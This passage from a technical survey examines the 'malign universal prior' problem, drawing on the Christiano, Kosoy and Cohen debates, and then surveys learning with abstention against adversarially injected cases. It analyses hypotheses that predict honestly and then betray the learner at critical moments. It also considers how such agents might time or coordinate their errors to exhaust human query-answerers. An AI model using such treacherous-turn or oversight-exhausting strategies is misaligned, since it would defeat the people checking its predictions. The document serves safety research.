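To calculate p₀ and p₁, the learner has to compute what every surviving hypothesis predicts. Christiano expected efficient learners to run just one hypothesis most of the time, as a MAP predictor does. For such a learner, the rule would multiply the computation needed for each answer by about ε/δ. With a ratio of 1,024, the learner would do about 1,000 times as much computation, even in rounds when it didn't ask for help.

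Kosoy thought that efficient learners could probably consider several plausible hypotheses. Her example was the malign hypothesis itself, an efficient program that somehow accounts for two possibilities, its own universe and the one it is attacking. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to write such an algorithm. A malign hypothesis might also have an easier task than the learner, since it might only need to consider a short list of possibilities, while the learner must search widely enough to find the truth.

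One of Kosoy's suggestions for neural networks was to train a second network for each prediction, forcing it to predict the opposite. The designer would then compare how quickly the two networks trained, or how large their parameters were. If the second network fitted the data almost as easily, the learner would query. But this compares only one explanation for each answer, while the proof depends on the total weight of all the hypotheses supporting each answer. Many individually light hypotheses may together outweigh the best single one, as in Poland and Hutter's example.

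### When the person's answers vary

If the person's answers are partly random, a malign hypothesis can differ from the true one by making a harmful answer slightly more likely. A single reply no longer rules out either hypothesis, so the halving argument fails.

Christiano expected the rule to generalise to this case and require about ε²/δ² queries, but did not derive the figure. The square is plausible because detecting a change of size s in a probability takes about 1/s² observations. If Christiano is right, a ratio of 1,024 would need about a million queries instead of 1,000, and a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ about 10⁶⁰.

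Kosoy thought that moving from deterministic to random answers was mostly a technical complication. Cohen was less sure, because probabilities can approach zero and still have an infinite sum. If they can only be 0 or 1, approaching zero means that they are all 0 from some round onwards, so their sum is finite. He did not know whether this difference would cause a problem here.

Suppose the person says "yes" half the time, and a malign hypothesis raises that probability by 1/(10t) in round t. The shift is 10 percentage points in the first round and 0.1 points in the hundredth. The expected evidence against this hypothesis totals only about a twentieth of a bit over infinitely many rounds, so the learner never rules it out. But a learner that followed it would give, on average, about 1.4 extra "yes" answers in the first million rounds, and that number would grow without limit. A proof that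 covers random answers would have to show that such shifts either do no harm or trigger enough queries.

Malign hypotheses can also gain weight relative to the truth by luck, but the chance that the malign-to-true ratio ever rises to k times its starting value is at most 1/k. This follows from the argument Cohen and colleagues used for the top set.

### Harmless answers that add up to harm

Before writing the sketch, Kosoy considered assuming that following any non-malign hypothesis is safe at any given moment. She called this cheating, because a sequence of actions may be dangerous even if each action comes from a different non-malign hypothesis.

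Suppose an assistant handles three bills for an owner whose account can cover only two. Three harmless hypotheses of equal weight each have a fixed list of the bills the owner would pay:

| Bill | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay | pay | don't pay | pay |
| 2 | pay | don't pay | pay | pay |
| 3 | don't pay | pay | pay | pay |

The account has enough money if the assistant follows any one hypothesis throughout, but following the majority on each bill overdraws it. If each hypothesis has a weight of 0.3 and ε is 0.05, the majority leads by 0.3 on every bill, so the assistant pays all three without asking. The proof still holds, since the non-malign hypotheses alone would have given the same answers. But the example violates the assumption that a predictor made up of non-malign hypotheses is safe.

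More feedback would help in this case. If A is true and the owner confirms each decision before the next, the assistant discards C after the first bill. A and B then disagree about the second bill and neither has a lead, so the assistant asks.

Kosoy suggested assuming instead that every dangerous strategy has high Kolmogorov complexity relative to the demonstrator. Any program that produces such a strategy would have to be long, even if it were given a full description of the demonstrator. A short procedure, such as taking a vote among models of the demonstrator, would then be unlikely to produce a dangerous strategy by accident.

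The assumption that dangerous strategies are more complex than safe ones is most plausible if causing harm takes a long series of unusual decisions. Where a single wrong answer can be catastrophic, dangerous strategies may be almost as simple as safe ones. "Pay every bill" is a very simple strategy, and "copy the demonstrator, but reverse the answer in round 1,001" needs only a short fixed program plus about ten bits to specify the round.

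### From thresholds to shared beliefs

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy focuses on bringing the learner's beliefs closer to the user's. She counts an AI as aligned if it pursues the user's goals according to the user's beliefs, updated on any extra evidence the AI has. A learner whose initial beliefs differ too much from the user's may come to accept a malign hypothesis that the user would never have endorsed.

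An ordinary Bayesian learner can differ from its user in this way because each one's hypotheses describe its own observations. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Simulators who want to affect the world have more reason to simulate Alice's point of view, so Alice gives more weight to being in a simulation than Bob does.

Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the universe and the computations that run in it, without giving any agent's observations a special status. If Alice can observe Bob closely, simulating her experience requires simulating Bob too. Bob should then also expect to be in that simulation, and the two should give this possibility similar weight. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

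If the conjecture holds with the learner as Alice and the user as Bob, a malign simulation hypothesis would no longer seem much more plausible to the learner than to the user. But the conjecture is still informal, and Kosoy is unsure whether humans should count as physicalist agents. Simulators might also need only a crude copy of the user, which the user would not recognise as themselves. Kosoy doubts that this would fool the learner, and suggests designing the learner to count such copies as the user if necessary. Even if the learner and the user agreed, a designer would still need values for ε and δ to use the margin rule.

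## How much prior weight malign hypotheses have and when they would err

The margin rule may need about ε/δ queries, so a designer has to know how much more prior weight the malign hypotheses have than the true one. Christiano thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, but Cohen's best guess in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was that the simplest malign hypothesis is longer than the simplest honest one and therefore has less weight. They also disagreed about whether malign hypotheses would err in separate rounds, which can require far more queries than erring together.

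### Agents inside short programs

The main reason to expect a high ratio is Christiano's argument about agents in the universal prior, which he published in 2016. It has four premises:

- A short program can describe a universe in which intelligent agents evolve.
- Some of those agents would want to influence decisions in other universes, and could control what their program outputs.
- Such a program can predict a learner's observations as well as the true hypothesis does, while being shorter.
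- The agents would falsify a prediction when it matters.

Xu estimated the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading the output from a cell. Xu puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, but considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The starting pattern is the least certain part, because nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 grid leads to intelligent life. However, a learner facing an important decision would already have seen at least a million bytes of data. Any program that accounts for all of that data will be long, and the agents' universe adds little to its length.

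It is less clear that the agents would make the attempt. They would have to work out how other universes use the prior, which takes enormous computing power that they might prefer to use for something else. In the discussion of Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano answers that they could hold a lottery and make the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, which would reduce their hypothesis's weight by about 7 bits. If malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by 1,000 to 1, halving the chance of an attempt reduces their share of the weight only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. Still, Christiano's main doubt about the argument is whether any advanced civilisation would want to do this.

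Cohen's main objection is that the agents could not control the output. A program writes its predictions to a place that nothing inside the simulated universe can observe. For every program that writes a 1 after some event, an equally short program writes a 0, and the agents would see the same things in both. Christiano replied that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty, since it needs an output rule that happens to read the data from one particular camera on Earth. He added that the agents could cover many rules at once by encoding their message in the highest-energy events in their universe, in gigantic structures and in vast numbers of cameras. Cohen conceded that writing a message somewhere makes it slightly more likely to appear in the output, but he thought the agents' control would be very weak and imprecise.

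Agents with opposite aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest universe of agents could outweigh all the others, because weight halves with every extra bit. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with 1 per cent probability, so they would rarely interfere with each other.

Wyeth was originally sceptical for a different reason. If the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then people should also believe they are probably in one, and a learner that takes the simulators seriously is not making a mistake. Kosoy once argued similarly that if a malign hypothesis explained the laws of physics much better than its rivals, we would probably be living in a simulation. She withdrew the argument after Christiano pointed out that a malign hypothesis can do well without explaining the laws of physics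 any better, as long as it explains why the learner observes the world from where it does.

A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* treats the problem as one of decisions instead of beliefs. The simulators try to influence the learner only if it will do what they want, so they have no reason to try if it firmly refuses. But this requires the learner to reason about the simulators' motives, which a learner that merely averages its hypotheses doesn't do.

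### Guessing which observations matter

A hypothesis about the whole universe must specify which part of the universe the learner observes before it can predict those observations. Kosoy calls this specification the hypothesis's bridge rules. If the learner sees the world through a camera, the bridge rules have to pick out that camera from everything else in the universe, which may take more bits than specifying the laws of physics.

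Agents in another universe could avoid most of this penalty by looking for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision, choosing one at random and reproducing that learner's observations. According to Christiano, the penalty for matching any particular learner is then only the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence.

Suppose the laws of physics take 150 bits and the bridge rules take 400, so the true hypothesis is 550 bits long. If the agents' program takes 200 bits and picking out one of 2¹⁵⁰ predictions worth influencing takes another 150, the malign hypothesis is 350 bits long. That makes it 200 bits shorter than the true one, even though it includes an extra universe.

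These figures are invented, and few people have suggested real ones. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of agents, and that about one decision in 1,000 is important. By ignoring other versions and less important decisions, the agents would save 20 to 30 bits on specifying the version and another 10 on specifying the decision.

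In Kosoy's earlier example, the same effect gave Alice, who was influential, more reason than Bob to believe that she was in a simulation. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy describes a being of godlike intelligence that is summoned to save a world, comes to believe it is in a simulation, and tries to please the simulators.

Cohen argued that a program can take the same shortcut without any agents. It can search for observations that matter to decision-makers and output those, and it would never betray anyone. The cost of locating the camera then appears on both sides and cancels out. What remains is whether it takes fewer bits to describe important observations directly or as something that evolved agents sometimes output. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen gave these estimates:

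| Step | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to output important observations | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray the learner | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the malign program | 96 | |
| Total for the direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

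By these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and outweighs the malign one by about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1. But the ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. Cohen soon lowered the estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the difference to 51 bits.

Christiano proposed replacing the first three steps with a single program that searches many universes for signals that agents have left to be found. He thought this search would almost certainly be simpler than a search for important observations. Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two searches differ by at most 8 to 15 bits. If the search for signals is 15 bits shorter, the malign program is still 5 bits longer than the direct one, because the agents' two decisions add 20 bits. But Christiano also thought that most of the 15 bits for the decision to output important observations would be unnecessary, since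 agents who leave such signals already intend to influence someone. If all 15 are dropped, the malign program is 10 bits shorter than the direct one, and its relative weight rises from 1/32 to 1,024.

### A hundred bits or none

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen also made a version of the objection that "predict well, then switch" must take more code than "predict well". Cohen argued that the part of a malign hypothesis that computes the truth, which is itself a hypothesis, must be simpler than the whole.

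Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that generates it. For example, a few lines of code can list the roughly 50 million primes below a billion. In the same way, a short program could generate agents who work out an accurate model of a human demonstrator, though writing out that model would take far more bits than the program.

The obvious response is that an honest hypothesis could use whatever reasoning the agents use to compress the human, without the betrayal. Christiano thought the whole problem depends on whether this is possible. If it always were, designers would need no deferral rule for malign hypotheses, because they could use the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Cohen said he mainly expected this to be the case and worked on the problem in case he was wrong. Christiano thought this expectation was clearly wrong for very powerful searches,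 where the simplest program may be a simple universe that agents have taken over, and probably wrong for smaller models too.

Cohen also asked whether Christiano's argument proves too much. If a malign hypothesis beats the true one, a second malign hypothesis should beat the first when the first generates the data, and so on without end. Christiano answered that the first malign hypothesis wins by replacing the learner's crude preference for short programs with a better prior, and that there is no reason for the same improvement to be available again.

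Christiano would find it surprising if the shortest honest and malign versions of a trillion-bit model were within 1,000 bits (0.0000001 per cent) of each other in length, unless skills and values are largely separate parts of the model. If the honest version is 1,000 bits shorter, malign hypotheses hardly matter, and if it is 1,000 bits longer, no threshold helps.

When malign hypotheses err separately, each extra bit of advantage they have in the prior doubles the number of queries. An advantage of 30 bits requires about a billion queries, which would take 34 years to answer at one per second. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano put the practical limit for confidence thresholds at about 30 bits, where malign hypotheses have 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. If the difference in length between the honest and malign versions were equally likely to be anything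 from 1,000 bits in favour of the honest version to 1,000 bits against it, there would be a 1.5 per cent chance of a malign advantage between 0 and 30 bits.

### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. Xu shows how odd the effects can be by inventing a version of Python that deletes every character unless it appears ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that executes it. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass that feature.

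According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant because any two machines give a sequence probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor, however long the sequence is. This is reasonable for the limit on total error. If a change of machine adds 100 bits to the true hypothesis, the limit rises by only 100 × ln 2, or about 69. But if the malign hypotheses stay the same length, the change multiplies the ratio of malign to true prior weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

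Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the prior deserves to be called universal. For any given sequence, the difference between its complexities on two machines "can be literally anything". Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. The method eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and any computable way of assigning those weights produces a prior of the same kind. So a designer who dislikes the malign-to-true ratio of one such prior can switch to another and still be guaranteed eventual learning, but would have to know which programs to favour.

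A real learner can't use any of these priors exactly. Sterkenburg presents a proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

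The malignity argument therefore applies to practical learners only if it survives approximation. Agents in an approximate prior would have less computing power than the learner, so they would have to predict its behaviour with an even cruder approximation. Kosoy expects the problem to persist because it requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would do. Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He thinks it arises when a learner is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, a situation designers should avoid for other reasons.

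### Priors designed to lower the ratio

The speed prior can penalise simulated civilisations because it lowers a program's weight by about one bit each time the program's running time doubles. Agents need a very long time to evolve, understand their universe and simulate others. But a true hypothesis that simulates physics from the beginning of the universe is also slow, so it would lose weight too. Xu adds that some universes may produce agents quickly, and cites an argument by Hubinger that even a fast program may contain a slower, malign one. For example, a program that searches for a fast neural network may spend a long time on the search.

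Xu also considers using very precise historical data to choose the universal machine at random. Agents who could not predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by concentrating on one version of the prior. This works only if simulating that history would take too much computation for them and different groups of agents can't cooperate to cover all the versions.

Kosoy's proposal in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* was a prior that gives every hypothesis a generous allowance for bridge rules. It generates a hypothesis in two stages:

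- It draws a program from the universal prior to represent the laws of physics.
- It draws a finite automaton to represent the bridge rules. This is a simple machine that reads the program's output one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. Large automata are fairly common, and the connections between their states are random.

The laws of physics are probably short but slow to compute, while bridge rules are probably long but quick to compute. A random automaton can be very complicated and still run quickly, so a malign hypothesis should no longer gain much from shorter bridge rules. The new prior differs from the universal prior only by a constant factor, but Kosoy points out that the malign advantage is also only a constant factor.

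A commenter who had tried a similar idea objected that "giant" universes pose a problem for it. A very short program can run all other programs in turn. If the prior doesn't penalise complicated bridge rules, they can pick out the output of any one of these programs, however long that program is. The prior would then no longer favour simple laws of physics.

Kosoy replied that the bridge rules are not free in this sense, because a random automaton is unlikely to be the right one. To pick out a program of n bits, the automaton needs about n states connected in a particular way. Suppose it has m states in total, with m much larger than n. There are roughly mⁿ ways to assign the n roles to its states. Each of the n states has two outgoing connections, one for each symbol, and each leads to the right place with a probability of 1/m. The probability of success is therefore about

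mⁿ × m⁻²ⁿ = m⁻ⁿ,

compared with 2⁻ⁿ for drawing the program directly. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is about 10⁻³⁰⁰ instead of 10⁻³⁰. The same calculation makes any one complicated set of bridge rules unlikely, including the true one, so the proposal presumably needs many different automata to work equally well. Kosoy thought that it should be possible to prove a theorem about this prior but did not state one.

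Christiano found the approach frightening, because attackers could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy was more optimistic and argued that most biases in the prior would affect ε and δ in similar ways. A prior biased towards a certain kind of universe favours attackers who evolved in such universes, but those attackers will tend to share the bias and aim at universes like their own. This makes them less competitive with the true hypothesis in ours.

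Christiano preferred a learner that takes into account whatever the attackers notice. If the attackers gain weight by concentrating on important decisions, the learner should also give extra weight to being in an important situation. In Cohen's accounting, the learner would then get the direct program's shortcut without needing 30 bits for it.

Kosoy later suggested detecting simulators and discarding the hypotheses that contain them. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the learner can look for agents among the programs that a hypothesis describes. It would then identify its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These include its programmers and any simulators. The learner drops any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Kosoy acknowledged that the definition of a precursor might have serious gaps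 and that she had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier.

The classifier would have to be extraordinarily accurate to solve the problem alone. If it removes 99.9 per cent of the malign weight, the ratio falls by only ten bits. To reduce a 100-bit advantage to ten bits, it could miss at most about one part in 10²⁷ of that weight. If it discarded the true hypothesis, the deferral rules' guarantees would no longer apply.

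### Together or one at a time

A malign hypothesis loses its weight if it errs and the learner then sees the right answer. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that enough data should therefore remove the influence of malign hypotheses before anyone relies on the predictions, although nobody can calculate how much data that takes. He noted that this guarantee fails when the predictions influence what happens. Christiano added that the agents behind a malign hypothesis could wait to err until an important decision on which the learner gets no feedback. A learner that asks for the right answer whenever its hypotheses disagree gets feedback, but it may have to ask very often.

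How often depends on how many malign hypotheses err in the same round. The table assumes that each has the same weight as the true hypothesis and that the learner queries at every disagreement:

| Share of the remaining malign hypotheses that err in each such round | Queries with a 30-bit advantage | Queries with a 100-bit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Only one hypothesis | about 1.1 billion | about 10³⁰ |
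| One in a million | about 8 million | about 56 million |
| 1 per cent | about 1,700 | about 6,500 |
| 10 per cent | about 190 | about 650 |
| Half | 30 | 100 |

If even one malign hypothesis in a million errs in each of these rounds, an advantage of 100 bits can be overcome, though not easily. When malign hypotheses err can therefore matter more than the ratio of prior weights.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen expected many malign hypotheses to err at the same time, because some moments are much better for causing harm than others. Spreading out the errors would help malign hypotheses as a group by exhausting the person who answers the queries. But a hypothesis that errs at a poor moment drops out, and only the others benefit from the extra query. Agents who care about their own goals would therefore each choose the best moment for themselves.

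Christiano thought competent agents would avoid a crowded moment for selfish reasons. If an error at the most harmful moment is 99.99 per cent likely to trigger a query, an agent does better to choose a less harmful moment with a lower risk. He compared the agents to firms that can sell in any of many countries. If there are more countries than firms, no firm has to sell where competition has driven profits to zero.

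Hubinger questioned whether the agents would fail to coordinate. Cohen replied that they act only once and can't influence one another, and that if two cooperate, a third benefits just as much without contributing. Hubinger pointed out that some hypotheses do cooperate, and argued that these should eventually outcompete the others. Cohen answered that they would need a larger share of the gains than the free riders to do so. He compared the free riders to people who pick fruit from public trees before it is ripe, leaving none for those who wait. Also, if cooperative agents do not arise naturally in simple universes, specifying them takes extra bits, which lowers their prior weight.

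Another commenter suggested that agents might cooperate because their goals partly overlap. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of taking control and a 99.9 per cent chance of ending the experiment might prefer to let another malign agent succeed. Cohen expected this to be rare, since most agents would see little value in a world run by a stranger. But civilisations that can simulate one another have more ways to coordinate than isolated programs do. In his replies to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano thought it reasonably likely that they would bargain early in their history to avoid wasteful competition.

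Christiano's strongest argument that malign hypotheses would err in different rounds does not require them to coordinate. Suppose that the designer will allow a billion queries, that there are a billion competent malign hypotheses, and that whatever they gain the designer loses. If the learner fails to query in even one of the billion rounds where an error would do the most harm, some hypothesis could have erred there and done at least as much harm as an error in the billionth-worst round, and a competent hypothesis would have done so. Choosing at random when to query barely helps. With two billion malign hypotheses, the learner queries with a probability of at most one half in at least one of the two billion worst rounds, so the expected loss is at least half the harm of an error in the two-billionth-worst round. Christiano noted that the argument is not fully formal.

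How bad this is depends on how quickly the harm decreases further down the ranking. A program that answers one sales representative's email may never face a billion dangerous decisions, but a system that runs millions of machines might.

Cohen replied that the learner does not have to choose in advance which rounds to protect. The malign hypotheses make their predictions first, and the learner queries only if they disagree with the truth. If α is low enough to keep the truth in the top set, a deterministic hypothesis triggers a query every time it tries to betray the learner. If the agents behind these hypotheses understand this, they can only hope that others will trigger so many queries that the designer loses patience and raises α. None of them has a reason to betray the learner first. If they all wait, they predict correctly and the learner works as intended, but the designer can never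 safely raise α, even after years without a disagreement.

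## Abstaining when an adversary chooses the cases

A malign hypothesis does harm only on cases where it errs. The rules described so far limit that harm through the number of such hypotheses or their prior weight. Another approach is to assume that an adversary supplies the awkward cases and ask how well a learner can do if it may abstain. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a model, called the adversarial injection model. The learner has a set of hypotheses but no prior, so the designer doesn't need to know δ or ε.

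### Clean and planted cases

Before the first round, the adversary picks the true hypothesis from the learner's set and picks a probability distribution for ordinary, or "clean", cases. In each of T rounds, the adversary either lets through a random clean case or plants a case it chooses, and it must decide which to do before seeing the clean case. The learner answers "yes" or "no" or abstains, and then sees the right answer. It never finds out which cases the adversary planted, but the answers it sees are always correct, even for those cases.

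A wrong answer counts as a mistake whether the case was clean or planted, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the case was clean. The learner can therefore track its mistakes, but it never knows how many of its abstentions count against it.

Goel and colleagues had in mind a doctor who declines to diagnose an illness outside their field, and a self-driving car that returns control to the driver in unfamiliar weather. Blanchard and colleagues give an example that fits the scoring more closely. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work before the branch is decided. A wrong guess wastes work. Waiting gives up a gain in speed if the program is ordinary, but if someone wrote the program to fool the processor, waiting loses nothing compared with never guessing.

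The results depend on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of hypotheses. A set of hypotheses shatters a group of cases if, for every possible combination of answers to those cases, some hypothesis in the set gives that combination. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest group that the set shatters.

Suppose each email has a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and is spam if its score reaches an unknown cut-off. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, but their VC dimension d is only 1. The cut-offs can't shatter two emails with scores of 0.3 and 0.6, because any cut-off that makes the first spam also makes the second spam. If spam is instead everything within an unknown range of scores, d is 2. For a finite set of N hypotheses, d is at most log₂ N, and often much less.

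If all cases are clean, a learner makes few mistakes when d is small. But even when d is 1, an adversary can plant every email in the middle of the range of scores that is still undecided. A learner that always answers is then wrong about half the time for as long as this continues.

Enumeration, which abstains whenever surviving hypotheses disagree, makes no mistakes here and abstains on few clean emails. After n clean emails, the undecided range lies between two neighbouring scores, so the next clean email falls into it with probability about 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to about 28 abstentions on clean emails. Planted emails can only narrow the range.

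For most other sets, enumeration abstains too often. Goel and colleagues describe a case with two ranges of positive scores, one of which hardly ever occurs among clean cases. Until the learner finds the second range, it abstains on almost everything. The number of clean abstentions depends on the star number. This is the size of the largest group of cases for which some base hypothesis has, for each case, a rival that differs from it on that case and on no other case in the group. Christiano's N decisions contain such a group with N − 1 members, which is also the number of queries that enumeration may need there. But the VC dimension d of Christiano's hypotheses is 1 for any N, because no hypothesis outputs "stop" more than once. A rule whose abstentions depended on d instead of the star number could therefore abstain far less often.

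### The version with all cases at once

The model grew out of PQ learning, introduced in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), in which the learner sees all the test cases before answering any. The learner gets labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled test cases from a distribution Q, which may be completely different. It has to make few errors on Q while rejecting few cases from P. Limiting rejections from Q would make no sense, because a learner that meets only unfamiliar cases should reject them all.

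Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another classifier in the set that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees on many test cases, and rejects all cases on which the two differ. It repeats this until it can find no other such classifier. With d = 10 and a million cases of each kind, their theorem guarantees with 99 per cent probability that the classifier errs on at most about 6.8 per cent of cases from Q and rejects at most about 3.4 per cent of those from P. These bounds shrink roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of cases, and they proved that no learner can do better in general.

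Rejectron needs the test cases in advance because an attacker who finds one image that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal by itself, so the attack is detectable only from the cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse an attacker who replaces any number of test cases, and they count a rejection as false only if the case was untouched. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) counts false rejections the same way, as does the injection model. A learner in the injection model can't wait for a cluster to form, but it gets the right answer after each round.

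### If the learner knows the clean distribution

Suppose the learner knows how often each kind of clean case occurs but not which hypothesis is true. Blanchard and colleagues summarise how much is still undecided in a single number. Let V be the version space and ρₖ(V) the probability that V shatters k random clean cases. Then ρ₁ is the chance that surviving hypotheses disagree about a clean case, and ρ₀ is 1 as long as any hypothesis survives. The weighted shattering potential is

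Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + b × ρ₁(V) + b² × ρ₂(V) + … + bᵈ × ρ_d(V),

where b is a positive number that the designer sets. For each new case, the learner calculates what the potential would be if the right answer were "yes" and what it would be if the right answer were "no".

- If both values are more than three-quarters of Θ(V), it abstains.
- Otherwise it gives the answer with the higher value.

If the answer turns out to be wrong, the learner deletes the hypotheses that supported it. The lower of the two values then becomes the new potential, so each mistake reduces the potential by at least a quarter. The potential starts at no more than (1 + b)ᵈ and never falls below 1, because the true hypothesis always survives. Therefore

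number of mistakes ≤ d × log(1 + b) ÷ log(4/3).

In the spam example, suppose the scores of clean emails are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1,000 and the undecided range is 0.2 wide. The potential is then 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201. The next email's score splits the range into parts 0.15 and 0.05 wide. The potential would be 151 if the wider part remained and 51 if the narrower part did, so the learner gives the answer that would leave the wider part. If that answer is wrong, only 0.05 remains undecided. Once the range is narrower than 1/3,000, three-quarters of the potential is less than 1, and the learner abstains on every email within the range. By then it has made at most 12 mistakes, compared with the formula's limit of 24.

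Clean cases rarely lead to an abstention. If the hypotheses that say "yes" to a case and those that say "no" both shatter some group of k clean cases, then V shatters that group together with the new case. The two values therefore add up to at most Θ(V) plus the weight of all the groups that the new case extends in this way. An abstention requires a sum of more than 1.5 × Θ(V), so the extra weight must exceed half of Θ(V). For a random clean case, however, the extra weight is at most Θ(V)/b on average, because each extended group counts b times as much in Θ(V) as the group without the new case. The chance of exceeding half of Θ(V) is then at most 2/b, which gives

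expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T ÷ b.

For d = 10 and a million rounds, the limits are:

| b | Mistakes | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

Raising b from 1,000 to a million doubles the limit on mistakes but reduces the limit on clean abstentions a thousandfold. Goel and colleagues' original algorithm considered each group size separately and allowed a number of mistakes for each, so its limit grew with d². For the same figures, its limits are about 1,380 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. They conjectured that the limit should grow only linearly with d, and the new algorithm achieves that. But computing the potential generally takes time exponential in d, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists.

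### If the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that does not know the clean distribution cannot safely estimate it from past cases, because the adversary may have planted most of them. For example, the adversary can plant thousands of copies of a single email to make almost nothing seem undecided.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a count rather than a probability estimate. For each group of past cases, the learner checks whether the hypotheses that fit all the other past answers can produce every combination of answers for the group. Each group of k cases that passes adds bᵏ to the potential. The three-quarters test stays the same, but the potential can now grow by a factor of at most 1 + b per round, so b must be far below 1 to keep the number of mistakes low.

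The limit on clean abstentions comes from a reordering argument. In any history, at most about 2d/b cases would cause an abstention if they came last. Clean cases arrive in random order, so the chance that the ith clean case is one of these cases is at most about 2d/(b × i). For d = 10, a million rounds and b = 0.01, the simplest version of the algorithm makes at most about 33,400 mistakes and 29,700 clean abstentions. A learner that knows the distribution makes at most 480 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions.

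A refined version gives older cases more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor. For any s from 0 up to but not including 1, the designer can set b so that, up to constant factors, the learner makes at most

Tˢ mistakes and d × T^(1−s) expected clean abstentions.

Setting b to √(d/T) gives a total on the order of √(dT).

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) had already shown that some of this total is unavoidable even when d is 1. Its cases are the branching points of a large tree, and the true hypothesis labels them "yes" only along one hidden path from the root. The construction would divide a million rounds into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block shows random branches from one point on the path, and only one of about 1,000 branches continues it. The adversary picks one block at random to be clean, and the learner can't tell which because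 all the blocks look alike. An abstention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Until the right branch appears, an answer has about the same chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, its expected total of wrong answers and counted abstentions is on the order of √T.

Blanchard and colleagues extended this argument to every d. For some sets of hypotheses, any learner whose expected clean abstentions are at most A must expect at least dT/(1,024 × A) mistakes, when A is between d and T/32. Their algorithm's guarantee has the same form, so no other algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But the constants are far apart. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the lower bound is only about three errors in total, while the simplest version of the algorithm may make 63,000.

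*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first guarantee for every set with a finite VC dimension when the clean distribution is unknown. The algorithm runs a separate learner for every guess about which past cases are clean, one of which must be right, and combines the results. Ignoring logarithms, it makes about T^(3s) mistakes and d² × T^(1−s) abstentions on clean cases, for s up to 1/3. At best, the total grows as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. In the same month, Edelman and Goel obtained a rate of T^(2/3) for the special case of classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line.

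### Adversaries that react and answers that stay hidden

The reordering argument requires an oblivious adversary, one that fixes all planted cases and their timing in advance. An adaptive adversary can respond to the learner's answers and to earlier clean cases. If the clean cases came in a different order, it might plant different cases, so the argument fails. The guarantee for a known distribution does not depend on the order and holds against both kinds of adversary.

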